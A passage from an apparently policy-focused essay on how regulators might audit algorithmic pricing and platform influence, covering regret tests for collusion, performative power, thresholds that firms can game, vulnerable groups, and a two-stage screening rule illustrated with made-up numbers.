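The seller earns $95 a day on average. If it had charged $11 whenever it chose $12, it would have earned $10 more on half the days, so its calibrated regret is $5 a day. A seller that keeps passing up the gain from a lower price is not competing as hard as it could and may be colluding.

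A weaker test compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. In the example, that price is $10 and would have earned only $92.50 a day, so the seller would pass. Hartline and colleagues prove that two sellers can keep prices above the competitive level for long periods while both pass the weaker test.

An auditor sees sales only at the price the seller charged, and has to estimate the table's entries for other prices. An earlier version of the audit required algorithms to try every possible price occasionally. The new version drops this requirement and, for prices the seller never tried, assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. The seller passes if its regret is low even on that assumption.

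Costs are harder to handle because a seller can overstate them. Suppose a seller can sell 10 units at $12 or 15 units at $10. If each unit costs $4, the profits are $80 and $90, so a seller charging $12 has regret because it would have earned more at $10. If the seller persuades the auditor that each unit costs $7, the profits become $50 and $45, and $12 looks like the competitive choice. In simulations, Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices passed the audit when the auditor allowed costs far above the true ones. Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, which brings back the rule of reason.

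Regret and influence are different quantities. A monopolist that charges its most profitable price has no regret, however much it changes what people pay. A small landlord that follows a coordinated rent recommendation may have little influence on its city's rents but substantial regret, because it could earn more by undercutting the others.

### Influence is not harm

A regulator that penalised high performative power would penalise some of the most useful systems. A school warning system that raised graduation rates by ten percentage points would score higher than one that had no effect. The measure also doesn't distinguish the direction of a change, so an app that led people to walk 20 minutes more each day would score the same as one that led them to walk 20 minutes less.

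According to Hardt and colleagues, measuring harm in the same framework requires an outcome that matters to the people affected, a distance that reflects how much worse off a change makes them, and an action set that reflects what the firm does. Rent comes fairly close to meeting the first two conditions, since a tenant who pays $25 more for the same apartment is $25 worse off. Viewing time does not, because one viewer may enjoy six extra minutes while another watches them compulsively.

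A high score is not harmful in itself, which is a good reason not to fine a firm for one but a weaker reason not to investigate the firm. Having 45 million users is not harmful either, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses that number only to decide which firms must assess their risks. Measured influence could serve the same purpose, provided that investigators then examine who gained and who lost.

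### A low result does not clear a system

Suppose the law requires an investigation when a platform's power exceeds 2 minutes of viewing a day. An experiment gives only a lower bound on power, so it can show that a platform is above this threshold but not that it is below.

Firms will present low results as evidence that a system needs no oversight. To limit this, a regulator could list the changes it tested, give the result an expiry date and repeat the test after any major redesign. It could also test changes that are likely to have large effects, such as switching off personalised recommendations. Even then, the test could miss an effect, since on X switching the algorithm on had a detectable effect on political opinions but switching it off did not.

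### Averages, reach and vulnerable groups

A platform might change the behaviour of a billion people by 1%, while a lender might change the behaviour of ten thousand people by 40%.

| | Platform | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Average change | 1% | 40% |
| Average change × people | 10,000,000 | 4,000 |

Performative power is an average, so it ranks the lender first. Multiplying that average by the number of people puts the platform ahead by a factor of 2,500. Neither ranking reflects what changed. A 1% increase in viewing may be trivial for each person, while a 40% fall in borrowing could stop people from buying a home or keeping a business open.

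An average can also hide a change confined to a small group. If the ten thousand people were users of the platform and no other user changed their behaviour, the platform's average change would be 0.0004%. A trigger should therefore use at least three figures: the average, the total and the largest change in any group that the regulator has named in advance. Naming the groups first matters because checking 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level would produce, on average, one false alarm even if the system had no effect.

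Detecting a large effect on a small group takes fairly few people once the group has been identified. About 82 people in each arm are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, by the formula used earlier for randomised tests. Identifying the vulnerable people is harder, particularly when this requires health or financial data that the platform does not hold.

### Several firms, one supplier

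Suppose 20 landlords each own 2% of a city's apartments and all follow one supplier's advice to raise rents by $25 a month. Each landlord raises the average rent across all the city's renters by $0.50, and together they raise it by $10. If the threshold for oversight were $2, none of the landlords would require it, even though their joint effect is five times the threshold. Measuring each landlord's effect only on its own tenants would not solve the problem, because almost any business can change what its own customers pay.

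Hardt and colleagues show that when users are spread evenly among identical firms, the firms' individual powers add up to that of a monopoly if they collude. They mention common ownership, in which the same large investors hold shares in many competitors, as one possible cause of collusion. In real markets, the combined effect may be larger than the sum of the individual effects. In the German fuel study, the effects of stations that adopted pricing software when their competitors did not would have added up to about zero, but margins were much higher where every station adopted it.

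When one supplier is involved, the regulator can treat the supplier as the firm and a change to all its customers' recommendations as a single action. In the example, the supplier's power would be at least $10. The regulator has to know who uses which software, so requiring suppliers to disclose their customers would help.

That approach fails when competing firms use different programs that have learned to respond to one another, because no single supplier can change all the prices. The regulator would then have to study the whole market or apply a regret test to each seller.

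### Gaming the threshold

A platform could stay below a 2-minute threshold by splitting a change worth 5 minutes into ten changes worth half a minute each. Comparing the current system with the version from a year earlier would reveal the total effect. A firm might also stop running A/B tests if regulators could use the results against it, so the trigger for oversight should not depend on tests the firm chooses to run.

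Existing triggers for oversight have similar weaknesses. Platforms count their own users, and an AI developer can stop training just below the compute threshold with a model almost as capable as one just above it.

Measured influence is harder to evade in one respect, because a platform that switches autoplay off before a test could still switch it back on, and the action set can include that option. But a well-behaved firm may have no way to lower its score. A platform that never exploited its viewers would keep the same power for as long as they would respond if it made a change. The law would need to distinguish between the power that triggers an investigation and the conduct that justifies a remedy.

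### A two-stage rule

Running an experiment on every deployment would be slow and expensive. A regulator could instead begin with a cheap screen based on reach and use, then order experiments only for the deployments that the screen flags. The following made-up numbers show the trade-off:

- There are 1,000 deployments, of which 50 need oversight because they have a large and harmful influence.
- The screen flags 200 deployments, including 40 of those 50.
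- An experiment correctly identifies 80% of the deployments that need oversight. It also flags 10% of those that do not, for example because their influence is large but harmless.

One variation, consistent with Fybish and Susnjak's grid, is to place high-stakes uses such as credit and medical care directly under oversight. Suppose 40 of the 200 flagged deployments are high-stakes, and 20 of those 40 need oversight.

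| Rule | Experiments | Deployments under oversight | Missed cases | Needless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0 | 200 | 10 | 160 |
| Experiment on every deployment | 1,000 | 135 | 10 | 95 |
| Screen, then experiment | 200 | 48 | 18 | 16 |
| Screen, then experiment except for high-stakes uses | 160 | 70 | 14 | 34 |

Adding the experiment to the screen removes 144 cases of needless oversight but misses 8 more deployments that need it. Ignoring the cost of the experiments, this is worthwhile if missing one such deployment is less than 18 times as harmful as overseeing one needlessly. That seems likely for a shopping recommender. For a system that influences who receives medical treatment, a missed case could easily be more than 18 times as harmful, which is the argument for letting high-stakes uses skip the experiment. That exemption avoids 4 missed cases but adds 18 needless ones,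 so it is worthwhile if a missed case is more than 4.5 times as harmful.

Of the missed cases in the third row, the experiment fails to detect 8 and the screen never flags the other 10. The 8 could stay on a list for retesting, since a low result does not rule out a strong influence. No later experiment will find the other 10 unless the regulator also tests some unflagged deployments. That is expensive, because a random sample of 80 from the 800 unflagged deployments would contain, on average, only one of the ten. Reports from users and competitors would be a cheaper way to find some of them, although people can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

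The screen could use data that regulators already collect, such as user numbers and the AI Act's categories of use. It should count the people a system affects as well as its direct users, so that it flags software that a few hundred landlords use to set rents for thousands of tenants. The second stage requires the power to order experiments, which the CMA has for digital markets. Even 160 experiments would be far too many for a regulator with no experience of running them. It could start with a few firms it has already designated and use the results to replace the made-up error rates in this example with measured ones.
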